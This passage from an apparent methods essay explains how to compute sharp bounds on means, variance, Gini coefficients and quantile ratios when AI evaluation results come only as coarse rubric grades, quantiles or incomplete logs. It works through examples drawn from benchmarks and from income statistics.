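Sometimes a reader has no grades, only a few quantiles, such as the median and the quartiles. The problem is the same, except that quartiles fix the share of answers in each bin at a quarter and the bin edges vary, whereas a rubric fixes the edges and the shares vary.

Iwasawa and Nakanishi (2026), in *Quantile-Only Regression*, derive the sharp bounds on the mean. Let *Q*(τ) be the score that cuts off the lowest share τ of the answers, and let the published shares be τ₁, τ₂ and so on. Add the known ends of the scale as *Q*(0) and *Q*(1). Then

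lower bound = Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × *Q*(τₖ)

upper bound = Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × *Q*(τₖ₊₁)

where the sums run over all the gaps between neighbouring shares, including the gaps next to 0 and 1. Each slice of answers sits first at the bottom of its range and then at the top.

Suppose a developer publishes quartiles of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is at least (0 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85)/4, or about 0.588, and at most (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 1)/4, or about 0.838. The two sums differ only in the ends of the scale, so the bounds are exactly a quarter of the scale apart, whatever the quartiles are.

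Three unevenly spaced quantiles can give tighter bounds than the quartiles. If the developer had instead published 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, the mean would be between 0.65 and 0.855. The width falls to 0.205 because the low scores in this example are spread out and the high ones are close together. Iwasawa and Nakanishi find that even spacing minimises their error bound for interpolated means, but that the best placement for bounds depends on where the scores change quickly. If the quantiles cover only the graded answers, the bounds must allow the missing answers to have any score on the scale. With 15% missing, the quartile bounds widen to about 0.50 and 0.86.

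A test on American school results shows how wide such bounds can be. The 2024 national mathematics assessment for eighth-graders publishes both means and percentiles for 104 groups of pupils, so Iwasawa and Nakanishi could compute bounds from the percentiles alone and check them against the published means. Pupils who were not economically disadvantaged scored an average of 28.4 points higher than those who were, on a scale from 0 to 500. The interval for this gap ran from −104.7 to 140.0 using only the quartiles, and from −37.7 to 75.1 using five percentiles. Both intervals include zero, so neither shows which group did better.

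Interpolating between the quartiles gave an estimate of 29.3, close to the truth. However, its 95% confidence interval of 28.6 to 30.1 missed the truth because it accounted only for sampling error, not for interpolation error. Testing more pupils would only have narrowed the interval.

### Levels with an order but no numbers

This arithmetic relies on knowing the boundaries between bins. Many rubrics have only an order. A judge picks "poor", "adequate", "good" or "excellent", and the evaluator codes the choices as 1 to 4 and averages them. If the four bins in the example were like this, their boundaries could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Mean quality would be close to 0 if all the boundaries were close to 0 and every answer was near the bottom of its level, and it would be close to 1 if all the boundaries were close to 1 and every answer was near the top. The log would therefore put no useful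 limit on mean quality, though the share of answers that were "good" or better would still be between 0.51 and 0.66.

Putting numbers on the rubric doesn't necessarily help. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted the results to a 0–100 range. Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale lowered the average on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 97.4 to 93.3. On IFEval, a fifth of the grades moved by more than 10 points, which is the most that finer rounding alone could move a grade if the judge gave whole numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their definitions, and found that this affected every tested judge to some degree. An evaluator who wants real edges should tie them to something a grader can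 check, such as the share of a program's tests that pass.

Knowing only the order of the grades may not be enough to tell even which of two averages is higher. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) makes this argument about surveys that ask people whether they are "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. An earlier draft (Bond and Lang, 2014) extends the criticism to any ordered scale with a few categories, such as cleanliness grades for restaurants.

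The grades given to two models, A and B, record only the order of the levels, and answers within a level differ in quality. Any stretching of the quality scale that preserves the order therefore fits the grades equally well. Model A has the higher mean under every such stretching only if, at every quality threshold, the share of A's answers above it is at least as large as the share of B's, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The grades show these shares only at the boundaries between levels, so within a level, all of A's answers might be near the bottom and all of B's near the top.

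For three levels, this leads to a very strict condition, which Bond and Lang (2018) set out in an online appendix. A must have no answers in the lowest level, B must have none in the highest, and A's share in the highest level must be at least as large as B's share in the middle one. They checked nine well-known findings about happiness, and none met the condition. Few comparisons of AI models would meet it either, since most models produce at least one terrible answer and one excellent one.

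Even if each model's quality is normally distributed, changing the scale can reverse which model has the higher average unless both have exactly the same spread. Suppose A's quality has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5, and B's has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.7. Replacing each quality *x* with e^(*cx*), where *c* is a positive constant, stretches the top of the scale and changes the mean to e^(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2), where *μ* and *σ* are the original mean and standard deviation. The two models tie when *c* = 2(0.6 − 0.5)/(0.7² − 0.5²), or about 0.83, and B leads for any larger *c*. At the tie, B's scores are less skewed than American incomes, Bond and Lang's reference point, so the stretching need not be extreme.

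Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that many comparisons are safer than this suggests. They first consider the simpler case in which each level has one average value that is the same for both groups. Then a change in the coding can reverse a comparison only if one group has more answers at or above some level and the other group has more at or above a different level. With three levels, that means one group has more answers at both extremes. Take three models graded on a three-level rubric:

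| Model | Poor | Fair | Good | Average, coded 1, 2, 3 | Average, coded 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2.05 | 2.225 |
| C | 15% | 45% | 40% | 2.25 | 2.475 |

B has more good answers than A but also more poor ones, so which has the higher average depends on how the grades are coded as numbers. A's average is higher when the step from poor to fair is more than 1.5 times the step from fair to good. C has fewer poor answers and more good ones than either, so its average is the highest under every coding.

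Reporting the break-even ratio lets readers judge whether it is plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik put it at 2.11 for the relation between American happiness and national income. They argue that people use response scales roughly linearly, though less so with only three options, and they consider the reversals that rely on differences within a level highly speculative. But their evidence concerns people, and the results of Kim and colleagues are a reason not to assume that language-model judges behave similarly. A strong model's "good" answers may also be better than a weak model's. C's lead over A is therefore solid if a "good" answer is worth the same on average from either model, and only suggestive otherwise.

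*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises leaderboards for treating ordered scores as evenly spaced, an error that more data cannot fix. It proposes a statistical model that estimates uneven spacing, but the estimates depend on the model's assumed shape. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends routinely reporting whether a result still holds when the scale is stretched.

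Another option is to report a statistic that stretching can't change. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) uses medians. In the 1,000-task example, the median answer is in the third level whether the 150 missing answers were all the worst in the log or all the best. The pass rate at a boundary between levels is also unaffected by stretching, and is usually easier to explain.

### Groups of tasks that must all be passed

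Some benchmarks give credit only when a model passes every task in a group. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when to act on a request, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. Its tasks come in groups of six, made up of three matched pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of obstacle, but acting is the right decision in only one. A model that always acts would make the right decision on half the tasks and fail every group.

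GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completed responses to 8,455 of 8,640 tasks and hit its token limit on the other 185. Counting every missing answer as wrong gives a lower bound on the share of groups that pass, and counting every missing answer as right gives an upper bound. A group with an observed wrong answer fails in both cases.

| Rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Complete cases only |
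|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 83.46% | 85.60% | 85.29% |
| Both decisions in a pair | 70.12% | 73.45% | 72.95% |
| All six decisions in a group | 34.86% | 36.53% | 38.73% |

The last figure in the table, 38.73%, cannot be the pass rate for all 1,440 groups. It is the rate among the 1,296 groups with no missing answers, of which 502 passed. Using it for all groups assumes that the other 144 would have passed equally often, which adds about 56 passes. But 120 of those 144 already contained a wrong answer, so at most 24 could have passed, and the true rate cannot be higher than 526/1,440, or 36.53%.

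This can't happen with a simple pass rate when nothing is known about the ungraded answers, because any pass rate among them is possible. Here the incomplete groups were only partly ungraded, and dropping them threw away known failures. The truncations were also far from random. Of the 185, 149 came from the largest of the three problem sizes, and 115 came from the one task type, out of four, that asks the model to allocate objects among people.

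Anyone computing these bounds needs the individual answers. If Li and colleagues had recorded only that 144 groups were incomplete, the upper bound would have been 44.86%, and 38.73% would have looked reasonable. Accuracy on single decisions is even less informative about how many groups are fully correct. If truncations count as wrong, the model made 1,429 errors. Depending on how those errors were distributed, the number of fully correct groups could range from 11 (0.8%), with at most one error per group, to 1,201 (83.4%), with the errors concentrated in as few groups as possible.

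Li and colleagues also checked whether each response contained a usable action, question or repair as well as the right decision. At least 83.46% of responses had the right decision, but only between 32.57% and 34.71% met this stricter standard, so truncation cannot explain the gap. Every group of six contained at least one completed response that failed the stricter check, so the rate of fully correct groups under that standard is exactly zero, whatever the 185 missing responses would have been.

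## Bounding variance, quantile ratios and concentration

Two models with the same average quality can fail in different ways. One might lose a few marks on every task, while the other does most tasks perfectly and does very badly on the rest. To distinguish such models, evaluators sometimes also measure how spread out the scores are, or how much of the failure comes from a few tasks.

*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) compares four models at writing code for Microsoft's .NET platform. The GPT model had the lowest average correctness, 96.37%, and the highest standard deviation, 15.37 points, which the paper takes as a sign of a split between fully correct and badly failed answers. That seems right, because with this average the standard deviation would be 18.7 points if every answer had scored either 0 or 100, and 0 if every answer had scored 96.37.

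Testing can also take fewer runs when failures are concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ran small models on many variants of the same school maths problems. For one model and one problem, 82% of the failures came from variants in which a particular fraction was 2/7. Sampling more heavily from failure-prone variants cut the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate by a factor of up to 156. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between computer-using agents, failures clustered across checks for 12 of 15 models, so that a task tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four.

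These measures also have bounds when grades are coarse, but we can't find them with the method that worked for averages. In the 1,000-task example, putting all 850 graded answers at the bottoms of their bins gives a variance of 0.0756. Putting them all at the tops gives the same variance, because the bins are equally wide and every answer moves by the same amount. Treating these two values as the bounds would wrongly imply that the coarse grades determine the variance exactly.

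### Nonlinear functions and nonlinear summaries

Suppose a customer values each answer at the square of its quality, so that a half-right answer is worth a quarter of a right one. Although the square is nonlinear, its average is no harder to bound than average quality. Squaring the edges of each answer's bin, then averaging the lower and upper edges separately over the 850 graded answers, gives bounds of 0.256 and 0.531.

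This works because the average is linear in the distribution. If half the tasks come from one set and half from another, the average square over all of them is halfway between the two sets' average squares. Each answer contributes separately to the average, so the evaluator can set each contribution to its extreme without considering the others.

Variance is a nonlinear summary, meaning that it is computed from a distribution but is not a plain average over it. How much an answer adds to the variance depends on its distance from the mean, and the mean depends on every other answer. For example, answers that all score 0 have no variance, and neither do answers that all score 1, but pooling equal numbers of each gives a variance of 0.25. Quantile ratios and the Gini coefficient are also nonlinear summaries.

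Bounding each part of a summary such as the variance separately gives bounds that are correct but far from sharp. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. For the graded answers, the average square is at most 0.531 and average quality is between 0.425 and 0.675, so this shortcut gives an upper bound of 0.531 − 0.425², or about 0.351. No distribution on a scale from 0 to 1 has a variance above 0.25. The shortcut's bound is too high because it puts every answer at the top of its bin to bound the average square and at the bottom to bound the average.

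### Pushing scores apart and pulling them together

Suppose two answers in the third bin have qualities 0.60 and 0.65. Lowering the first to 0.55 and raising the second to 0.70 spreads the qualities out while keeping the same grades and mean. We can keep moving the two apart until one reaches the edge of the bin, then repeat with another pair. When no pairs are left, at most one answer in each bin is strictly inside it. To minimise the spread, we move the answers in each bin together until they all have the same quality.

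Stoye (2010), in *Partial identification of spread parameters*, uses this idea to derive general bounds. They apply to any measure that never falls when scores move apart around an unchanged mean. Such measures include the variance, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure industry concentration.

The pushing argument doesn't determine how many answers go to each edge. Stoye therefore fixes the mean at a hypothetical value. Among the distributions with that mean, the "dispersed" one has the largest spread: answers below some threshold sit at the bottoms of their bins, and answers above it sit at the tops. The reverse arrangement, the "compressed" distribution, has the smallest spread. The evaluator repeats this for every possible mean and keeps the most extreme results.

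The variance of the 850 graded answers is largest, at 0.151, when the scores in the four bins are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 respectively. It is smallest, at 0.030, when they are 0.25, 0.50, 0.536 and 0.75, where 0.536 is the overall mean. The standard deviation is therefore between 0.174 and 0.388. Using bin midpoints gives 0.275.

Fixing the mean also shows which combinations of mean and standard deviation are possible. Average quality can reach 0.675 only if every answer is at the top of its bin, and then the standard deviation must be 0.275. If a report gave a separate range for each, the ranges would include many pairs of values that no set of answers could produce.

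### The Gini coefficient with ordered bins

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two answers drawn at random, divided by the average quality. It is 0 when all answers are equally good and close to 1 when a few answers have nearly all the quality. If we number the *n* answers from worst to best, with qualities *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it equals

*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *y*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *y*ᵢ)

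Economists have bounded the Gini index from grouped incomes for over fifty years. Gastwirth published bounds in 1972 and showed that the method then used by the US Census Bureau often gave estimates outside them. Gastwirth and Krieger (1975), in *On Bounding Moments from Grouped Data*, found the distributions that minimize and maximize a wider class of averages when the mean of each group is known. Cowell (1991), in *Grouping bounds for inequality measures under alternative informational assumptions*, worked out the form of the solutions for many inequality measures. Ogwang and Wang (2004) explain in *A Modification of Silber's Algorithm to Derive Bounds on Gini's Concentration Ratio* that one motive for this work was that single estimates were sensitive to the shape of the curve researchers assumed.

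Stoye's results cover the Gini when only the bins are known. *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (Banks, Glinnan and Komarova, 2026) adds ways to compute sharp bounds when there is other information or when the ranges overlap. It starts with the simplest case, in which every answer belongs to one of a fixed set of ordered bins.

The pushing and pulling argument has already reduced the possible distributions to ones with a handful of values. The formula for *G* then shows where those values must be. Raising the *i*-th answer slightly increases the numerator in proportion to 2*i* − *n* − 1 and the denominator in proportion to *n*. So the Gini rises if

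(2*i* − *n* − 1)/*n* > *G*

and falls if the left side is smaller than *G*. Improving a bad answer makes quality more equal, and improving a good one makes it less equal. The crossover comes a fraction (1 + *G*)/2 of the way up the ranking, roughly speaking.

For the lower bound, all the answers in a bin move together, in a direction that depends on the bin's average rank. Answers in low bins move to the top of their bin, and answers in high bins move to the bottom. Average rank rises from bin to bin, so the direction switches at most once. With four bins, this leaves five candidates instead of all sixteen combinations of tops and bottoms. The upper bound has the opposite pattern, bottoms first and then tops, except that the switch can fall inside a bin and split it.

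These are the candidates for the 850 graded answers, leaving aside any split:

| Bins before the switch | Values for the lower bound | Gini | Values for the upper bound | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.359 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.237 | 0, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.176 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 | **0.167** | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 1 | **0.410** |
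| 4 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.226 | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.359 |

The Gini coefficient is between 0.167 and 0.410, and bin midpoints give 0.277. The coefficient is half the average difference between two answers, divided by the mean. This is 0.10/0.60 for the distribution that gives the lower bound and 0.205/0.50 for the one that gives the upper bound.

The exact maximum splits the top bin. At a Gini of 0.41, the crossover falls just before the 600th of 850 answers, but the top bin starts at the 596th, so the first four answers in that bin should be at 0.75 instead of 1. This raises the Gini from 0.41000 to 0.41001.

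Assuming a smooth distribution of quality does not narrow the bounds. Although 255 answers would never all have a quality of exactly 0.75, Banks and colleagues point out that a smooth distribution can bunch arbitrarily tightly around the same few values. Limiting how tightly answers can bunch would narrow the bounds, but the limit would need a justification.

Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives much worse bounds. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) suggests this method for the Gini in machine learning, starting from upper and lower limits on the whole distribution. If we write the Gini as a rank-weighted average of quality divided by mean quality, minus 1, and bound the two averages separately, the upper bound for the graded answers is 0.947.

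### Measuring the concentration of failure

A high Gini for quality means that a few answers have much of the quality. To find out whether a few answers account for much of the failure, an evaluator can compute the Gini of each answer's shortfall, which is 1 minus its quality. The differences between answers stay the same size, but the denominator uses the average shortfall rather than the average quality. For the graded answers, the Gini of the shortfall is between 0.195 and 0.515, with 0.339 at the midpoints.

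The split inside a bin is larger here. At the maximum, 36 of the 170 answers in the second-lowest quality bin have a quality of 0.25 and the other 134 have a quality of 0.50. Moving only whole bins would give 0.513.

A top share, such as the fraction of the total shortfall that comes from the worst tenth of the graded answers, may be easier to explain than a Gini. The worst tenth here is 85 answers, all in the lowest bin. Their share is largest when they score 0 and every other answer is at the top of its bin. The average shortfall is then 0.35, of which they contribute 0.10, or 29%. Their share is smallest when the whole lowest bin is at 0.25 and every other answer is at the bottom of its bin. They then contribute 0.075 out of 0.525, or 14%. The worst tenth therefore account for between 14% and 29% of the shortfall. They would account for 10% if it were spread evenly, so the grades show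 that the shortfall is somewhat concentrated.

None of this adds much to a plain pass/fail score. When every answer is worth 0 or 1, the Gini of quality equals the failure rate. To study concentration with pass/fail grades, an evaluator could run each task many times and use each task's failure rate as its score.

### Turning a ratio into a linear program

The switch-point rule is enough when bins are the only information. If a developer has also published, say, the mean, the candidates in the table may not match it, and the evaluator needs a more general search method. Banks and colleagues use the fact that, once the answers are sorted, the Gini is one weighted sum divided by another. Top shares and quantile ratios also have this form.

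Linear programming is a standard way to maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and software can solve very large linear programs. A ratio is not a weighted sum, but in 1962 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published a way to handle ratios by rescaling the variables so that the denominator is always 1.

For the Gini, divide every quality by the unknown mean. Call the results *z*ᵢ, and let *t* be 1 divided by the mean. If answer *i* has a range from *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ, the problem becomes

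maximise Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *z*ᵢ / *n*²

subject to *a*ᵢ*t* ≤ *z*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ*t*, *z*₁ ≤ *z*₂ ≤ … ≤ *z*ₙ, Σ *z*ᵢ = *n* and *t* ≥ 0

The problem is now linear in the unknowns *z* and *t*. The bin edges scale with *t*, so the rescaled answers still have to fit their grades. Dividing the solved *z* by *t* recovers the qualities. In the upper-bound distribution with values 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 1, the mean is 0.50, so *t* is 2 and the rescaled values are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" gives the lower bound.

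The program has one unknown for each answer plus one for *t*, so the example has 851 unknowns. A log with millions of answers can be scaled down, because copying every answer the same number of times leaves the Gini unchanged. In the example, a program with 34, 34, 51 and 51 answers in the four bins would give almost exactly the same bounds as the full log.

Banks and colleagues also use a method by Werner Dinkelbach, which finds the largest ratio by testing a series of trial values. To test whether the Gini could be as high as a trial value *λ*, they maximise the numerator minus *λ* times the denominator, which here is half the average difference minus *λ* times the mean. If the maximum is positive, some distribution has a Gini above *λ*, so the next trial value should be higher. If it is negative, no distribution has a Gini as high as *λ*, so the next value should be lower. If it is zero,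 *λ* is the upper bound.

Dinkelbach's original method picks the next trial value from the distribution it has just found. Banks and colleagues use bisection, which halves the remaining range each time. These are the first five steps for the graded answers:

| Trial value | Largest result | Upper bound must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.044 | below 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | above 0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.018 | above 0.375 |
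| 0.4375 | −0.014 | below 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 0.002 | above 0.40625 |

After twenty steps, the remaining range is less than one millionth wide. Four ordered bins don't need this much work, since a table of five candidates is nearly enough to find the answer, but the same steps also work when ranges overlap.

### Quantile ratios

A quantile ratio compares two points in the ranking, such as the 90th percentile and the median. When the bins are ordered, its bounds are easy to compute from the edges of the bins that contain the two quantiles. The upper bound is the top of the higher quantile's bin divided by the bottom of the lower quantile's bin. The lower bound is the bottom of the higher quantile's bin divided by the top of the lower quantile's bin, or 1 if that is larger, because a higher quantile can't be below a lower one.

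Missing grades are easy to include too, since all they can do is move each quantile up or down the ranking.

| Ratio of percentiles | Graded answers only | Midpoints, graded only | All 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th to 50th | 1 to 2 | 1.4 | 1 to 2 |
| 75th to 25th | 1.5 to 4 | 2.33 | 1.5 to infinity |
| 90th to 10th | 3 to infinity | 7 | 3 to infinity |

The 150 missing grades don't affect the first ratio, because the median stays in the third bin and the 90th percentile stays in the top quarter of the scale wherever those answers fall. They can affect the second ratio. If all the missing answers scored 0, the 25th percentile would drop into the lowest bin, where it could be 0.

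Stoye points out that quantiles away from the ends of a distribution are generally less sensitive to missing data than the variance or the Gini. But a range of 1 to 2 is not very informative here, because the 90th percentile could equal the median or be double it. Finer bins would narrow the range, but grading the missing answers on the same rubric would not.

### When missing grades overlap every bin

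The Gini formula gives each answer a weight that depends on its rank. With ordered bins, we can assign these weights in advance, because every answer in the second bin is at least as good as every answer in the first, and we can number the answers within a bin as we like. We can't do this for an answer with a missing grade, because its range is the whole scale, which overlaps every bin, so it might be the worst answer in the log or the best. Its weight depends on the quality we choose for it, but we must fix the weights before solving the linear program above.

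Banks and colleagues treat overlapping ranges as a separate problem. They ask how many answers have each possible value, rather than what quality each answer has. For the Gini, those values can be limited to the ends of the ranges and any exactly known scores, which in the example are 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.

The numbers of answers at these values must meet Molinari's condition for fitting the log, which sets a minimum for every stretch of the scale. Banks and colleagues add a maximum, the number of answers whose ranges touch the stretch, and prove that limits of these two kinds are sufficient. In the example, at least 255 and at most 830 answers must lie between 0.50 and 0.75. The example needs 18 such limits, plus the requirement that the total is 1,000.

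To find the lower bound on the Gini, the method tries each of the five values as a threshold. For each one, it moves every answer as close to the threshold as the answer's range allows and then computes the Gini. An answer whose range contains the threshold moves exactly there, one whose range lies below it moves to the top of its range, and one whose range lies above it moves to the bottom. The smallest of the five results is the sharp lower bound.

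| Threshold | Lowest bin (170) | Second bin (170) | Third bin (255) | Top bin (255) | Missing (150) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.455 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.159 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.147** |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.209 |

For the upper bound, the search pushes answers away from the threshold instead. Answers whose ranges lie below the threshold take their lowest values, and those whose ranges lie above it take their highest. Answers whose ranges contain the threshold can go to either end, so there are more combinations to check. A threshold of 0.75 is inside or on the edge of 660 ranges. Answers with the same range are interchangeable, so only the number at each end matters. This reduces the combinations from 2⁶⁶⁰ to about 9.9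 million, which a computer can check quickly. Dinkelbach's method avoids this check by allowing fractions of an answer, but it introduces a tiny rounding error.

The Gini is largest when all 150 missing answers score 0 and the graded answers keep the values they had for the earlier upper bound. As a check, if a share *m* of all answers score 0 and the rest have a Gini of *G*, the Gini for all of them is *m* + (1 − *m*)*G*. With *m* at 0.15 and *G* at 0.410, this gives 0.499.

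The Gini coefficient for underlying capability is between 0.147 and 0.499 across all 1,000 tasks, compared with 0.167 to 0.410 for the graded tasks alone. For delivered performance, which counts refusals as 0, the lower bound rises to 0.244. The upper bound stays at 0.499 because it already counts refusals as 0.

The usual conventions give very different Gini coefficients for the same log. Using bin midpoints and dropping the missing answers gives 0.277. Scoring the missing answers as 0 raises it to 0.386, and scoring them at the middle of the scale lowers it to 0.262. Banks and colleagues warn against filling gaps with midpoints or averages when measuring inequality, because this mechanically makes the scores look more alike.

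Different summaries can have different worst cases. The Gini coefficient is largest when all 150 missing answers are set to 0, but the variance is largest when 139 are set to 0 and 11 to 1. The standard deviation can range from 0.161 to 0.413. An evaluator who wants bounds on both measures has to run a separate search for each, rather than fill in the log once and compute both from it.

### Where the method strains

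Ratios become uninformative when the denominator can be close to zero. If all 1,000 of a model's answers on a benchmark were in the lowest bin, the Gini of quality could be anywhere from 0, if every answer had the same positive score, to 0.999, if one answer scored 0.25 and the rest scored 0. If every answer scored 0, the Gini would be undefined. Banks and colleagues assume that the denominator is positive for every distribution that fits the data, and their bootstrap for sampling error also requires that it not be close to zero.

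The Gini of the shortfall has the same problem at the other end of the scale. It breaks down when a model is nearly perfect, because its denominator, the mean shortfall, is close to zero. That is also when evaluators are most likely to ask whether the few remaining failures have something in common. They could add finer bins near the top of the scale or report the variance, which doesn't divide by the mean shortfall.

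Scales with no maximum, such as the time or money an agent spends on a task, are a problem here as they were for averages. Stoye notes that if a variable has a minimum but no maximum, missing values leave the variance with no upper bound and the Gini with no informative one. Quantile ratios can still have a finite upper bound. For example, if fewer than 10% of the times are missing and the rest are exact, the 90th percentile is bounded above.

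Assuming a maximum value for an open-ended range makes the bound finite, but the bound then depends on the maximum chosen. In a survey of household savings, Banks and colleagues first assumed that nobody in the open-ended top range had more than £300,000. Raising this maximum to £1.5 million moved the upper bound on the Gini coefficient from 0.792 to 0.883. An evaluator can avoid this problem by setting a time or spending limit before the run and making it part of the definition of the target quantity.

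Computation gets harder as the number of different ranges grows. The example has only five, counting the whole scale. But suppose quality is the average of seven criteria and the judge sometimes fails to score one or two. Each answer's range then depends on which criteria are missing and on the scores for the others. When Banks and colleagues added together just three kinds of savings, their problem had 57,358 constraints.

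When the unknowns are the numbers of answers at each value, a search that keeps increasing the objective will reach its maximum for any trial value in Dinkelbach's method, so maximising the Gini is straightforward. Minimising it is a nonconvex problem with many local minima, and a search that keeps decreasing the objective can get stuck in one that isn't the lowest. The threshold search avoids this by checking a short list of candidates that is certain to include the overall minimum. Banks and colleagues worked out the computation for overlapping ranges only for the Gini, so someone who wanted another measure would have to find a similar shortcut or use slower software for nonconvex problems.

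The difficulty is reversed if the unknowns are the individual scores. *The algorithm by Ferson et al. is surprisingly fast* (Černý, Rada and Sokol, 2019) studies the variance of numbers known only to lie in given ranges. Finding the smallest variance is easy, but finding the largest is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be quick on every large problem. The paper proves that hard cases are extremely rare if the ranges are drawn at random from smoothly spread distributions, and that an improved version of an existing algorithm then takes little more than linear time on average.

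Rubric grades don't fit that assumption, because hundreds of answers share the same range. Applied as written, the algorithm might have to check 2²⁵⁵ combinations for a single bin in the example. Counting answers with the same range together reduces this to 256. The difficult cases have too many different ranges to count by hand and too much overlap for the algorithm to be fast.

Banks and colleagues apply their methods only to income and wealth, using the savings survey and American income tables from 1929 to 1971. The mathematics also applies to AI evaluations because it requires only numbers that lie in known ranges.

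## Adding published totals as restrictions

Evaluators who release only coarse grades sometimes also publish an average computed from finer scores. Such an average is a known total, because the exact scores must match it. Suppose a developer releases the grades from the 1,000-task example and reports that the 850 graded answers had an average quality of exactly 0.55. Their qualities then add up to 467.5. The 150 missing answers could add anything from 0 to 150, so mean quality over all 1,000 tasks is between 0.468 and 0.618, compared with between 0.361 and 0.724 from the grades alone. The total removes all the width that came from coarse grading, leaving only the 0.15 that comes from the missing grades.

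### How a total enters the calculation

Let *y*₁ to *y*ₙ be the unknown exact scores. A known mean *μ* adds the equation

*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ = *nμ*

This restriction is linear because it only multiplies each score by a constant and adds up the results. Banks and colleagues treat subgroup means and shares the same way and handle a known percentile by splitting the bin that contains it.

| Published figure | What it adds to the problem |
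|---|---|
| Overall mean | All scores add up to *n* times the mean |
| Mean of one category or bin | The scores in that group add up to its size times its mean |
| Share *ℓ* of total quality held by the worst tenth | The worst tenth's sum minus *ℓ* times the full sum is zero |
| Percentile, or pass rate at another cutoff | A new bin edge with a known number of answers on each side |
| Mean and standard deviation together | The average squared score |

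Evaluation reports include several of these figures. EverydayBench gives pass rates at more than one cutoff, scBench-Long gives average rubric scores as well as a pass rate, and Vals AI sometimes gives a score both with and without the fallback's answers. The comparison of models writing .NET code gives means and standard deviations.

A published mean and standard deviation together can give tighter bounds than the mean alone. The GPT model in the .NET comparison averaged 96.37 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15.37. From the mean alone, the share of its answers scoring 50 or lower could be anywhere from 0 to 7.3%. The standard deviation also fixes the average squared shortfall from 100, which narrows the range to between 1.4% and 5.9%. Because the lower bound is above zero, some answers must have failed badly, which the paper had only inferred from the large standard deviation.

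### How complicated the worst case can be

Without known totals, we only had to consider scores at the edges of bins to find the largest or smallest Gini coefficient, apart from rounding. With a known total, the scores at the edges may not add up to the right number, in which case some scores have to move inside their bins. Banks and colleagues prove that few different values are needed.

Their result covers the Gini, quantile ratios and other ratios of weighted sums. Suppose there are *D* bins and *q* linear restrictions, and at least one set of scores satisfies all of them. Then some set of scores attains each bound with at most *q* + 2*D* distinct values. Within any one bin, the number of distinct values is at most two more than the number of restrictions that involve that bin. (The bin must contain at least that many answers.)

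The two extra values are the bin's edges. Each restriction adds at most one more value. Suppose the only known total is the mean, and a solution has two groups of equal scores strictly inside their bins. We can raise one group and lower the other, keeping the mean fixed, or do the opposite. Along this path the Gini is a ratio of two straight-line functions, so it has no peak or trough. At least one of the two directions therefore doesn't move the Gini away from the bound we want, and we can continue that way until one group reaches an edge or merges with another group. With *q* restrictions, the same argument works whenever there are more than *q* interior groups.

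For the 850 graded answers with a known mean of 0.55, the largest possible Gini is 0.391, reached with 170 answers at 0, 170 at 0.25, 85 at 0.50, 170 at 0.75 and 255 at 1. The smallest is 0.173, reached when the answers in the four bins are at 0.25, 0.50, 0.583 and 0.75, respectively. There is only one restriction, and only the value 0.583 lies inside a bin rather than at an endpoint.

If the developer had instead published the mean of each bin, and these means had been the bin midpoints, the overall mean would again be 0.55, but the bounds on the Gini would be much closer together.

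| Information about the 850 graded answers | Lowest Gini | Highest Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 0.167 | 0.410 |
| Grades and the overall mean | 0.173 | 0.391 |
| Grades and the mean of each bin | 0.277 | 0.307 |

If only the overall mean is fixed, answers in the top bin can rise as long as answers elsewhere fall, which changes the Gini. Fixing the mean of each bin rules this out, so answers can only spread out around the mean of their own bin.

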